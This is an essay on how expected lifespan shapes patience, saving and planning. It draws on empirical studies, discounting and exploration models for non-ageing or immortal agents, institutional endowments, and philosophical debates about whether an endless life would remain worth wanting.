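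The difference in life expectancy is far larger here than in Sri Lanka, and people inherit the mutation by chance. But the disease can affect thinking and mood before diagnosis, so some carriers may leave education because they are already struggling. Even a healthy carrier who knows her status faces years of disability as well as an early death. Even if she is as patient as before, she may skip college because she will have to stop working early, or because she wants to spend her healthy years on something else.

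### HIV treatment in Malawi

HIV treatment allowed researchers to study a large gain in life expectancy among people who were mostly not ill. Malawi began offering free antiretroviral drugs in 2004, when its life expectancy was 47 years, and expanded the programme through existing clinics. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler studied rural areas that the drugs reached shortly before the 2008 survey. The median distance to a clinic with treatment fell from 27 kilometres to 9.

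Baranov and Kohler followed the same people from 2006 to 2010 and compared those who lived near a clinic with those who lived further away. By 2010, living about six kilometres closer had raised the chance of having any savings by 10 percentage points, a large increase given that only about 20% of people had savings in 2006. People who lived closer also spent more on their children's education, and their children completed 0.3 more years of school.

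The results were similar among people without HIV, who made up 96% of the sample, so recovery from illness can't explain most of the effect. Illness could, however, have affected the relationship preferences of men with HIV symptoms. People without HIV also had reason to expect longer lives, because a future infection would be less likely to kill them.

The researchers measured these expectations by asking people to show with ten beans how likely they were to die within a given period. Before treatment arrived, the average answer implied a 39% chance of dying within five years, compared with about 10% in the life tables for people in their late thirties. Respondents had lived through an epidemic and typically attended three funerals a month. If their estimate were right and the risk stayed constant, they would live only about ten more years on average, and the course in the earlier example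 would barely pay for itself. Living six kilometres closer to treatment added about six years to the life expectancy implied by people's answers.

Parents' life expectancy rose along with their children's, so Baranov and Kohler used the difference between boys' and girls' gains to isolate the effect of a child's own life expectancy. Each extra year of it added about 0.1 years of schooling, almost the same as in Sri Lanka.

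The rise in saving is harder to interpret. Someone who expects to reach old age may save for it, and parents who can't borrow may save for school costs. Both would save more without becoming more patient. But someone who expects a longer and healthier working life may need to save less.

People near the clinics did not spend more on seed or fertiliser, which pay off at the next harvest. This suggests that a longer payoff period mattered more than greater patience, because a more patient farmer would have more reason to buy fertiliser, while a longer life hardly affects its value. This evidence is indirect, since the extra school spending and saving may have left less money for farming.

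The main weakness is that the survey had no data on savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler could not check directly whether people near the clinics were already starting to save more. They estimated earlier savings from other information about the households and found no such trend. People who lived closer were also more likely to have a metal roof and a mobile phone, but the results held when they took this into account. They could not rule out that the effect of treatment came partly from better mental health, since people who worry less about AIDS may find it easier to plan, whatever they believe about how long they will live.

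### Are people more patient where lives are longer?

Sunde and colleagues measured time preference more directly in the 76-country survey where they linked longer remaining life to greater patience. Respondents chose between €100 today and a larger sum in 12 months, and were told to assume no inflation.

People live longer in rich countries, which also differ from poor ones in culture, schools and banks. But the researchers compared the gaps between age groups within each country, so a culture of thrift that made everyone more patient would not affect the result.

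Religion and language can also vary within a country. When the researchers accounted for these, along with income and education, patience still rose by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations for every ten extra years of life. Remaining years had no clear link with trust or altruism, so people with longer lives ahead did not simply give more favourable answers about themselves.

In *Longevity and Patience*, an earlier version of the study, Falk, Hermle and Sunde report a discount factor 5 percentage points higher for every ten extra years of life. A person who valued $1,000 a year from now at $700 would value it at $750 if she had ten more years to live. Better odds of living to collect the money can't explain so large a change, because her chance of surviving the year would have to rise by about 7%, which is impossible if her yearly risk of death is already 1% or less.

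A longer payoff period can't easily explain it either, because the money arrives after a year however long the person lives. If longer lives caused the difference, they must have changed how people value waiting. People who expect a long life may get used to making plans and investments, and become more patient through practice. People who thought their country's institutions worked well were also more patient, perhaps because they were more confident that a promised payment would arrive. Their views of institutions did not account for the link between life expectancy and patience, but something else that varies with both age and country still could.

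### Do impatient people die sooner?

Some of the link between patience and long life may exist because patience lengthens life, since impatient people may smoke more or put off seeing a doctor. *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2013) measured discounting in 406 older Americans without dementia and followed them for up to five years. Those who discounted more steeply were more likely to die during that time.

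Gladstone and Hundtofte (2023), in *A lack of financial planning predicts increased mortality risk*, found a similar pattern in much larger samples. They asked more than 22,000 older people in England and the United States how far ahead they planned their spending and saving, and then checked death records. A planning horizon one standard deviation shorter was associated with a 9% higher hazard of death in England over ten years and a 7% higher one in the United States over 22 years. Neither finances nor differences in life expectancy explained the result, which counts against the idea that these people planned less because they already expected to die soon.

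Sunde and colleagues reduced this problem by using life tables instead of each person's own health or expectations. A 30-year-old who smokes does not change the official death rates of older people in her country. Their estimates were almost the same when they predicted current life expectancy from tables dating back as far as 1970. But if impatience and smoking are passed down among men in a country, for example, their death rates could still partly reflect their impatience.

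### Bereavement

Losing someone close might make people feel that their own lives will be short. Pepper and Nettle (2013), in *Death and the time of your life*, found that people who had experienced close bereavements discounted future money more steeply and had children earlier, as life history theory predicts. But early deaths are more common in poor families and neighbourhoods, and poverty could itself lead to steeper discounting and earlier births.

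Liu and Aaker (2007), in *Do you look to the future or focus on today?*, found that young adults who had lost someone close to cancer made choices that favoured the long-term future. Such a loss may make young people think harder about what they want from the rest of their lives without making them expect to die sooner.

The response may also depend on how well people recover from the loss. In *The Economics of Losing a Loved One*, 75 bereaved people chose between money now and more money later. Those with more severe symptoms of prolonged grief discounted later money more steeply. All of them had lost someone, so exposure to death alone can't explain the difference. Depression could explain it, or people who were already impatient may have found it harder to recover. *Time without you* reports that widowhood worsened people's view of their future, but the study did not measure their choices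 between earlier and later rewards.

Bereavement also usually gives people little information about their own risk of death. A woman whose husband dies in a car crash has no reason to expect a shorter life, unlike a woman who learns that her father had Huntington's disease. These studies therefore test how people respond to death around them more than how they respond to having less time to live.

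### War and disaster

Studies of war and disaster also disagree. In 2012 Maarten Voors and colleagues reported that people in rural Burundi who had been exposed to violence during the civil war discounted the future more steeply, took more risks and were more generous to their neighbours. Sunde and colleagues found no significant link between people's patience and their exposure to political violence, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

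Two studies of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami reached opposite conclusions. Michael Callen found that Sri Lankan workers exposed to the tsunami were more patient than others. Alessandra Cassar, Andrew Healy and Carl von Kessler found that it had made people in Thailand less patient.

Survival odds alone don't predict either result, because someone who has lived through a tsunami is about as likely as before to survive the next year. Other consequences could make people more or less patient. A family that has lost its house may need money at once, while one that has received aid may be able to wait. War can also make people doubt that promises of later payment will be kept. Researchers also interview only people who survived and stayed, and these people may already have differed from those who died or left.

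### Deprivation

In a 2017 article, Pepper and Nettle tried to explain why people in deprived circumstances tend to save less, have children earlier and take less care of their health. They argued that poorer people have less control over whether they will live to enjoy a later reward. If dangerous work or polluted air may kill a man early whatever he does, he gains less by giving up smoking. On this view, his focus on the present is a sensible response to his situation rather than a failure of willpower. *Beyond personal control*, which discusses this idea, emphasises the role of developing self-control in such behaviour. Pepper and Nettle saw their account as compatible with some other explanations, because a behaviour can have both an evolutionary reason and a psychological account of how it develops.

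Much of this behaviour could result from a shorter payoff period. A man who expects to die at 60 has less reason to pay into a pension than one who expects to live to 85, even if the two are equally patient. Pepper and Nettle's argument needs a further step to explain why poorer people also discount money over a few months, a period in which even a high risk of death makes little difference.

The evolutionary model in *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) suggests that deprived people discount the future more steeply partly because they lose more by waiting, whatever dangers they face. A delivery driver who can't afford to repair his motorbike loses income every day he waits for the money, so $100 today may be worth more to him than $150 in two months, even if he is certain to live to 90.

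The two explanations predict different effects of policy. If the risk of early death makes poor people impatient, better medical care should make them more patient even if their incomes stay the same. If waiting costs are the reason, extra money should make them more patient even if their life expectancy doesn't change. The arrival of HIV treatment in Malawi was close to a test of the first prediction, because people expected to live longer but their reported earnings did not rise. But Baranov and Kohler measured saving and schooling, which could increase without any change in time preference.

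## Would an agent that did not age or die plan further ahead?

The villagers in Malawi expected to live longer once HIV treatment arrived, but they still aged and expected to die. Nobody can study people who do neither, so predictions of how they would plan must come mainly from models. Organisations with no natural lifespan offer a rough check on those models.

### Removing ageing

In 1985 Olivier Blanchard published a model in which people die but do not age, because everyone has the same hazard rate of death, p, at every age. As Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* explains, someone who has lived a thousand years is as likely to survive the next year as a newborn. The assumption makes a whole economy easier to model, because young and old look ahead in the same way.

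An agent in this model faces the same risk of dying each year, p, so its remaining life expectancy is always 1/p years. With p = 0.02 that is 50 years, about the same as for a 30-year-old American. Forty years later, the American can expect to live another 16 years, while the agent can still expect 50. Like Yaari's consumer with a constant hazard rate, the agent discounts the future at a constant rate of ρ + p, where ρ is its pure time preference.

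Removing ageing does not necessarily make an agent more patient. A non-ageing agent with the same average time left as a 30-year-old American has a 2% chance of dying within a year, against 0.13% for the American, so it has more reason to want a reward early. Over very long delays, such as a century, the non-ageing agent has more reason to wait, because about one in seven such agents will live to collect the reward and no 30-year-old human will.

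The bigger difference is that the agent has no reason to stop investing as it gets older. A woman with a 5% discount rate and only ten years left should turn down the course that costs 1 unit and adds 0.1 units a year to income. An agent with ρ = 0.03 and p = 0.02 also discounts at 5%, but the extra income is always worth 0.1/0.05 = 2 units to it, so it should take the course whether it is 30 or 300. If people turn from acquaintances to family because they see less time ahead, a non-ageing agent would lack that reason too.

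### Removing death

When p is zero, the agent discounts at ρ alone. For a young adult who discounts at 36% a year, becoming immortal would lower the rate only to 35.9%. A reward would still lose 99% of its value to her in about 13 years, so she would still plan only about a decade ahead.

Some of that impatience might be inborn. In the evolutionary models, selection favours impatience even at zero mortality if the population is growing. An agent with no pure time preference could still have other reasons to discount the future.

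One reason an immortal agent would still discount future rewards is that it can lose a reward without dying. If a company that owes it money has a 5% chance of failing each year, an immortal lender should discount the payment by about 5% a year for that risk, as a mortal one should. Over long delays, these risks matter more to the immortal lender. A human with no heirs can ignore a payment due in 200 years, but an immortal agent has to consider whether the company, the currency and the courts will still exist.

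An agent that did not age or die would also have reason to value future money less if it expected its income to grow. Suppose its income rises by 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to the agent each time its income doubles. A dollar received in 35 years is then worth half as much as a dollar now, even if the agent cares equally about its enjoyment at both dates.

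The agent's aims may also change. If it keeps half of its aims from one century to the next, after a thousand years it will have about one in a thousand of its original aims. On Parfit's view, it could reasonably care less about that distant self, which would add about 0.7% a year to its discount rate. A human life is too short for aims to change this much, so this reason for discounting matters more as lives get longer.

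### Trying something new

An agent with more time ahead has more reason to explore, because it can use what it learns for longer. Mathematicians study the trade-off between trying new options and sticking with familiar ones through bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options without knowing how much reward each one gives.

Suppose a known option pays 0.5 every time. An untried one has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it always pays 1. Otherwise it always pays nothing. One try reveals which it is. With N choices left, an agent that tries it can expect

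0.3·N + 0.7·0.5·(N − 1) = 0.65·N − 0.35

The first term covers the case where the new option is good and the agent keeps it. The second term covers the case where the agent wastes one turn and goes back to the known option.

| Choices left | Keep to the known option | Try the new one once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

Trying the new option pays only if at least three choices remain.

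If the choices never end, but the agent multiplies a payoff's value by a discount factor δ for each step of delay, the known option is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) in total and trying the new one is worth (0.3 + 0.35·δ)/(1 − δ). Trying the new option is worth more only if δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that does not discount and has 1/(1 − δ) choices left would get the same totals. An agent that never dies can therefore act like one with little time left if it is impatient. With δ = 0.5, it acts as if it had two choices left and never tries the new option. Engineers who train AI agents often set the discount factor directly.

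The discount factor here applies from one choice to the next, so it depends on how often the agent chooses. At a discount rate of 36% a year, δ stays above 4/7 as long as the choices are less than about 19 months apart. An agent with that rate would try a new restaurant, but if it could change careers only once a decade, it might never try a new career. At 5% a year, the longest gap between choices that keeps δ above 4/7 is about 11 years.

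In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a general rule for endless problems of this kind. The agent calculates a score for each option and always picks the option with the highest score. The score is the sure payoff per turn that would be just as attractive as having the option available. The untried option here scores 0.3/(1 − 0.7·δ), which is 0.3 for an agent that cares only about the present turn and 0.81 at δ = 0.9. For a very patient agent the score is close to 1, so it would give up almost any known payoff below 1 to try the option once.

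Even so, the immortal agent in this example stops exploring permanently after one try, because it learns everything from that try. It would keep exploring only if new options kept appearing or the old ones changed.

### How careful would it be?

An agent with a long future also loses more by dying. If life yields satisfaction u a year and the agent's hazard rate from unavoidable dangers is μ, the value of staying alive is u/(ρ + μ). The table shows this value and the smallest benefit that would justify an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death. It expresses the benefit as the time the agent would normally need to enjoy that much satisfaction.

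| Unavoidable hazard per year | Value of life, ρ = 0.03 | Benefit needed | Value of life, ρ = 0 | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20u | 7 days | 50u | 18 days |
| 0.001 | 32u | 12 days | 1,000u | 1 year |
| 0.0001 | 33u | 12 days | 10,000u | 10 years |
| 0 | 33u | 12 days | no limit | no benefit is enough |

The agent in the last row would live forever unless it took a risk that killed it. An agent that could not die at all would not need to worry about physical danger.

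How much more careful an agent becomes as its life gets safer depends on its pure time preference. An agent with ρ = 0.03 becomes somewhat more careful but never demands more than about 12 days' worth of satisfaction, while a perfectly patient agent (ρ = 0) becomes more careful without limit. Each improvement in safety also makes the next one more valuable to the patient agent. Halving its hazard rate from 2% to 1% adds 50u to the value of its life, and halving it again adds 100u. For the agent with ρ = 0.03, the same two steps add 5u and then 3.6u.

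People have fewer years to lose as they get older, but an agent that did not age would have as many to lose at 300 as at 30.

This caution does not apply to losses from which the agent can recover, since a long life gives it more time to recover. *The Perpetual Corporation* (Schwartz, 2012) lists investments that are volatile or hard to sell quickly among the opportunities open to an immortal investor. The same agent might keep all its savings in shares but refuse to ride a motorcycle.

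If living happily for ever has unlimited value, a 90% chance of it and a 10% chance of it both have unlimited expected value, so an agent that compares only expected values has no reason to prefer the first. One solution is to add up what each choice is likely to yield by a given date, and prefer the one whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. An agent using this rule would sensibly choose the 90% chance, but it would also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of death in return for a thousand extra years' worth of satisfaction, because after a trillion years the expected loss would be larger than the gain.

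Perfect patience (a zero discount rate) can be self-defeating even when there is no danger. Suppose an immortal agent has a fund that grows by 3% a year after inflation and can spend it only once. If satisfaction is proportional to the amount spent, waiting another year is always better, so the agent never spends anything, which is the worst possible result. Kaplow notes that a zero discount rate over an endless future leads to conundrums in some economic models. A small discount rate would not solve this problem, because the agent would keep waiting at any rate below 3%.

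A small discount rate solves the problem of unlimited caution. With ρ = 0.001, life can never be worth more than 1,000u. An unavoidable risk of death would also limit the value of life, provided the risk did not shrink too fast. If an agent's hazard rate started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the agent would have about an 87% chance of never dying, and if it were perfectly patient, it would again place no limit on the value of its life.

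### Are organisations with no natural lifespan patient?

Many universities have an endowment, an invested fund that helps pay their costs. In 1974 the economist James Tobin called the trustees of these universities "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present." He wrote that trustees assume the university is immortal and are supposed to have no time preference, so they want to know how much they can spend each year forever. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, points out that Tobin was describing how trustees think and did not clearly endorse it.

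Their spending roughly fits the description. Yale estimated that its endowment earned 4.5% a year after inflation and adopted a rule of spending 4.5% annually. In fiscal year 2025, American colleges and universities spent an average of 4.9% of their endowments, according to NACUBO-Commonfund. Their ten-year returns averaged 7.7% a year before inflation, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026). Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns* puts the median ten-year return after inflation and spending at 0.8%, so a typical old gift has gained slightly in purchasing power.

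However, a perfectly patient trustee would save more now than steady spending allows. A dollar that Yale saves becomes about $1.045 next year, after inflation. If next year's students matter as much as this year's and are no better off, $1.045 will do more good for them than $1 does now. A trustee who spends the same amount every year is in effect discounting future students' welfare at 4.5% a year. Hansmann likewise finds that constant spending is right only in very special cases, even for a university that does not discount its future students' welfare.

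Hansmann also gives reasons for a university to spend more now, similar to those an agent that did not die would have for discounting the future. Future students will probably be richer, so saving takes from the poorer generation to help the richer one. The university may decline, attract fewer students or lose out to better ways of teaching. It can also expect more gifts. Saving might still do more good in total, because over about sixty years endowments had earned around 4% a year while American income per person grew by around 2%.

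Foundations provide weaker evidence. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* reports that 90% of American foundations have no end date, and argues that this lets them pursue slow, experimental projects. But federal tax law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their investments a year, so their spending is a poor measure of their patience.

Companies seem much less patient, although they too can outlive everyone who works for them. In *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), James Poterba and Lawrence Summers reported on a 1990 survey of chief executives at the thousand largest American firms. On average, these firms required an investment to return 12.2% a year after inflation, well above what shareholders or lenders had typically earned. At that rate, $1,000 in fifty years is worth about $3 today. The executives also believed that their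 European and Asian competitors looked further ahead. If the executives were right, lifespan can't explain the difference, because those competitors had no natural lifespan either.

Firms still demand high returns. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read 74,000 passages from companies' calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. The average required return was 15.7%, while firms put their cost of raising money at 8.4%. These figures include inflation, so they do not show that firms have become more demanding since 1990. Part of the gap arises because many firms raise the required return to cover head-office costs that they leave out of a project's budget.

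Some of the gap between firms' required returns and their cost of capital is real. Gormsen and Huber report in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, a summary of their research, that the gap grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020 among American firms. The cost of capital fell over that time, and firms, especially those with little competition, were slow to lower their required returns.

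The return a company requires from a project does not measure its pure time preference. Even a perfectly patient company should reject a project that returns 5% if its shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that firms also require higher returns because investing now means giving up the option to invest later, when they may know more. A firm that is willing to wait can therefore look impatient. Uncertainty also shortens plans. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, found from surveys of finance chiefs that companies consider their forecasts reliable for only two years ahead.

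Companies do not last forever either. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that about half disappear within a decade or so, whatever their age. The hazard rate was roughly constant, at 5% to 6% a year, although some theories hold that old companies weaken as rules pile up and customers move on. Listed companies are therefore a fairly good real example of Blanchard's non-ageing agent. But their hazard rate explains little of the 15.7%. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the disappearances, and in a merger the business usually carries on and its shareholders receive something for their shares. Bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%.

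The main weakness of this evidence is that mortal people run these organisations, usually for a few years at a time. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) examines American research universities from 1987 to 2009. After investment losses, many paid out less from their endowments than their own rules called for, and they cut staff. The extra cuts in payouts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its size when the current president took office. That starting size should not matter to an institution that expects to last for ever, but it matters to a president who wants to leave a larger endowment than she inherited.

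## Would an endless life leave an agent anything to want?

The models of an endless life assume that every year brings the same satisfaction, so the agent always has a reason to go on living. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person who lived long enough would run out of such reasons. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler later argued that people could not value things as they do if they were not going to die.

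### Williams's argument

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. In Williams's telling, the heroine is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that keeps her at that age for 300 years. By 342, she is bored and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought that anyone would end up like her, given enough time.

Williams's argument, which Greene (2017) sets out in detail in *Value in Very Long Lives*, begins with the desires that can give a person a reason to go on living. He called these categorical desires. Examples are the desire to finish a novel or to see a child grow up, which she does not have only on the assumption that she will be alive. Other desires, which he called conditional, do rest on that assumption, so they can't give her a reason to stay alive. For example, if she is going to live, she wants a dentist to fix her tooth,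 but she does not want to live in order to have it fixed.

Williams then set two conditions that an endless life must meet for her to have a reason to want it. The person living it must be her, and it must suit the aims that make her want to survive now. It would not help her if someone with her body but none of her concerns were alive in a thousand years.

The last step depends on whether her character stays the same. Williams identified a person's character with the experiences that have made up her life and those she tends to seek out, and he thought both must be finite. If her character never changes, she will eventually have had every experience that suits it and will be bored. If it changes so much that she wants quite different things, her future life will no longer serve the aims she has now. The same is true if she lives a series of separate lives and remembers nothing of the earlier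 ones. In each case, she has no reason to want to live for ever.

Scheffler objects that the argument applies equally to a very long but finite life, according to the technology-ethics site IEET. No one knows whether a real person would tire of life at 342, as EM does.

### Would boredom be inevitable?

In a 1994 reply, *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, John Martin Fischer distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who does a thing once to prove she can may not want to do it again. But people return to good food, music and sex throughout their lives, as long as they leave time in between. Fischer argued that a person with a varied and well-spaced mix of such pleasures need not become bored in an endless life, any more than in an ordinary one.

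An ordinary life is too short to show whether a pleasure recovers completely. Suppose a woman goes to a concert every week and enjoys each one 0.001% less than the one before. After sixty years her enjoyment will have fallen by about 3%, which she would probably never notice. After 10,000 years it will have fallen by more than 99%. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, is similarly cautious about friendship and art, which philosophers often call inexhaustible although people have experienced them only in finite lives.

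Some desires seem harder to exhaust than a taste for concerts. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish self-focused desires, which are for one's own states or experiences, from other-focused ones. For example, a mother who has tired of every dessert may still want her child to enjoy one.

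Williams defined character in terms of experiences, which is a serious problem for his argument because people also want things that are not experiences of their own. Even if only a finite range of experiences suits a person, her reasons to live need not be finite. Scheffler finds a related puzzle in Williams's essay. People stay interested in life by losing themselves in other things, so their reasons to live are, in a sense, reasons not to live as themselves. Scheffler thinks this is true of mortals too.

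Forgetting could also prevent boredom. Greene points out that a meal at a favourite restaurant can seem fresh to someone who doesn't remember eating it before. If memories faded slowly, as they do now, a person could repeat an experience every few hundred years without knowing it. She would still be living a single life, because at every point she would remember the recent past.

Forgetting renews pleasures better than achievements. A scientist who forgets a discovery and makes it again gets to feel the excitement twice. But if she wanted to understand the universe, forgetting the discovery set her back.

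Greene also replies more generally that boredom is a fact about human psychology, which people may learn to alter. Doctors already treat anxiety and depression with drugs, and nobody thinks that a patient who recovers has become someone else. To show that boredom is inevitable, Williams would need to prove that a person could not remain herself for long enough without it. People also differ in how easily they get bored. Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was.

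A drug would solve only part of the problem, however. It could help a woman who is bored because her brain no longer responds to things that are still worth doing. But if she has finished everything she cared about, the drug would remove the unpleasant feeling without giving her a reason to live.

### Could a person change and still want to go on?

Williams's argument also requires that a person who changes enough to avoid boredom no longer has the life she wanted. Ferrero's account of how people plan suggests otherwise. On this account, a person at any given time tries to keep her commitments and projects consistent over only a limited stretch of her life. A woman of 40 may feel bound by promises she made at 35, but not by her ambitions at 12. The stretch moves forward as she gets older, so an endless life could be an endless series of overlapping stretches.

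Under this account, she always has a reason to live a little longer. It gives her little reason today to want to be alive in 10,000 years, when she may have none of her present aims. Parfit thought that weaker links between a person's present and later selves could justify caring less about the later self. But a woman of 20 also knows little about what she will care about at 80, and she does not conclude that she should die at 50. If Williams's condition is too strict for an ordinary life, it is unclear why an endless life should have to meet it.

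Gorman defends a version of Williams's argument meant to avoid this objection, but concludes that even the best version supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much that matters depends on whether a person could give up endless life later, as EM did.

### Does valuing anything require death?

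In his lecture *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler accepts that it is reasonable to fear death, but argues that people need to die if they are to remain confident that their activities are worthwhile. EM had things to live for and used them up, but Scheffler thinks someone who could never die would not have had such things in the first place, at least not in the way that people do.

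Ferrero quotes the main steps of Scheffler's argument that an eternal life would be, "in a sense, no life at all." Human lives have stages, from birth through maturity to decline, and each stage has its own tasks and rewards. People also understand loss, illness, harm and danger partly through the fact that they can die. Without those ideas, Scheffler thinks, it is unclear what health, safety or benefit would mean. Finally, people make every decision with limited time, so they have to work out what matters most to them. If time never ran out, they would not have to set priorities, and Scheffler doubts that values would guide them at all.

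Greene quotes Richard Wollheim, who had made a similar point about choice. An immortal would eventually get round to everything, so she would ask only which thing to do first, not which to do at all. She would decide by looking for the best moment, and "weather reports would gain an immense importance."

Ferrero replies that choices matter because opportunities are scarce, and that opportunities can be scarce even when time is not. If an immortal woman works abroad while her son is small, she will never get another chance to see him grow up. She has to decide what she cares about more, and she may regret her decision for ever.

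Ferrero sees no reason to assume, as the opposing view does, that everything happens in an infinite time and so every missed chance comes round again. The even numbers go on for ever without including 3, and a person could likewise live for ever without getting a missed chance again. Mortality does not always make opportunities scarce either. Someone with only a few things to do, all of which stay available, may have time for them all before she dies.

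The other steps are also open to doubt. Pain would still hurt an immortal, who could also suffer disappointment or betrayal. A person could conceivably stay in the mature stage of life forever. Some philosophers add that a life, like a story, needs an ending to make sense, but Ferrero compares life to a piece of music that keeps resolving its harmonies without ending.

Ferrero claims only that such a life is conceivable. It would require a world where new opportunities kept appearing and old ones kept closing, and he does not say the opportunities would be good. He even thinks a person might reasonably choose a mortal life over an immortal one.

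Greene suggests that a preference for having good things soon is another source of scarcity. An immortal who ignored everything more than a thousand years away would make decisions much as a person with a thousand years to live does. Similarly, an impatient immortal in the model of exploration behaves as if it had few choices left.

Niko Kolodny, whose comments appear in Scheffler's book, observed that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they hardly understand that they will die. This is good evidence that people can value things without being aware of their own mortality. It is weaker evidence against Scheffler's whole view, because he told 3:16 AM in *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value* that both knowing about death and actually being mortal shape people's values, and children are still mortal. Even so, children can experience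 time as limited without understanding death, for example when they have to stop playing at bedtime.

It is easier to accept a more modest version of Scheffler's claim, that people who did not die would probably value different things, or value the same things differently. They might feel no hurry to choose a career, and might admire courage less if nobody could be killed, but these changes would not leave them with nothing to value.

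### Goals that reach past death

People already pursue many goals whose results they will not live to see. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this merely because they would already be dead. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences, which also counts against Williams's account of character.

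Scheffler suggests that a cancer researcher in this situation might lose interest in her work. She does the work now even though she accepts that she may die long before anyone finds a cure, but it would lose much of its point if there would soon be no patients. He expects people to feel similarly about reforming institutions, keeping up traditions and having children.

Part of their distress would be about the violent deaths of people they love. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the last generation. James imagines widespread apathy, with people losing interest even in sex. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls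 this the "afterlife conjecture," using "afterlife" to mean that other people live on after one's own death.

People find their lives worthwhile even though everyone now alive will be dead before long. If the conjecture is right that they would not do so without future generations, then in this respect the existence of strangers who have not been born matters more to them than their own survival. Scheffler says that he would not hesitate to die sooner if the alternative were to live longer as the only human on earth, though he does not attribute this to altruism.

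He allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably remain important. A player who wants to put a hotel on her Monopoly property would have as much reason as before, because the hotel never really mattered.

One objection is that people in an infertile world would despair for selfish reasons, since nobody would look after the last generation in old age. Scheffler replies that they would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could care for them. Another objection is that they would be reacting to a shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would never have had much confidence in their activities.

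These replies, like the conjecture itself, rest on imagination, and Scheffler acknowledges that the conjecture is speculative. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive in both the asteroid and the infertility cases. Cholbi (2015) argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that the conjecture is less closely tied to Scheffler's account of valuing than Scheffler supposes.

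Scheffler himself raises the further difficulty that, if humanity will end in any case, it is not obvious why an earlier end should make so much more difference to what is worth doing now. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because this is billions of years away. Scheffler suggests that people can't really grasp such long periods. If so, perhaps they should be more troubled by the distant end, or less troubled by the nearer one. A doctor who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile no matter when humanity dies out.

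The examples from ordinary life are better supported than the conjecture. People make wills and work on cures they don't expect to see, and they need not be seeking symbolic immortality. A researcher who became immortal could still want patients to recover, though she could now expect to see the cure.

### Agents that can die and agents that cannot

Philosophers often mean different things by immortality, as IEET also notes. Ferrero distinguishes a guaranteed immortal, which cannot die, from a "contingently immortal" agent, which can die but might live for ever with enough skill and luck. A non-ageing agent with a constant hazard rate, by contrast, is practically certain to die eventually.

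Scheffler's argument applies mainly to an agent that cannot die. It has little force against one that can, because such an agent knows danger and loss and can't be sure of having time for everything. Even an agent that cannot die would have to make real choices if its opportunities were scarce. Greene adds that an immortal who did not know it was immortal could still mistakenly feel that its time might run out.

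Williams's argument applies both to agents that can choose to die and to agents that cannot, but it is much more worrying for those that cannot. EM could stop taking the elixir. An agent with the same option could enjoy life for as many centuries as it remained interesting, so it would lose little by taking Gorman's bet. An agent that could not die would have to live with the result for ever.

Some of the premises in these arguments concern any agent with goals, while others depend on features of human life.

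| Premise | Agents it concerns |
|---|---|
| A reason to go on living must come from a desire that does not assume survival | Any agent with goals |
| A future life is worth wanting only if it serves the agent's present aims | Any agent with goals |
| Choices require priorities only if the agent can't do everything | Any agent that makes choices |
| A fixed character will run out of suitable experiences | Agents that want only experiences of their own |
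| Repetition eventually causes boredom | Humans, and agents with a similar psychology |
| A life needs stages such as youth and decline | Humans, and other living things that grow and age |
| Projects lose their point if nobody lives on afterwards | Humans, and agents whose projects depend on others |

Whether an endless life would leave an agent with nothing to want depends on its goals, so the premises that apply to all agents do not settle the question by themselves. The Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno, whom Scheffler quotes, wanted "to live always, forever and ever." An agent that wanted existence for its own sake would never finish satisfying that desire.

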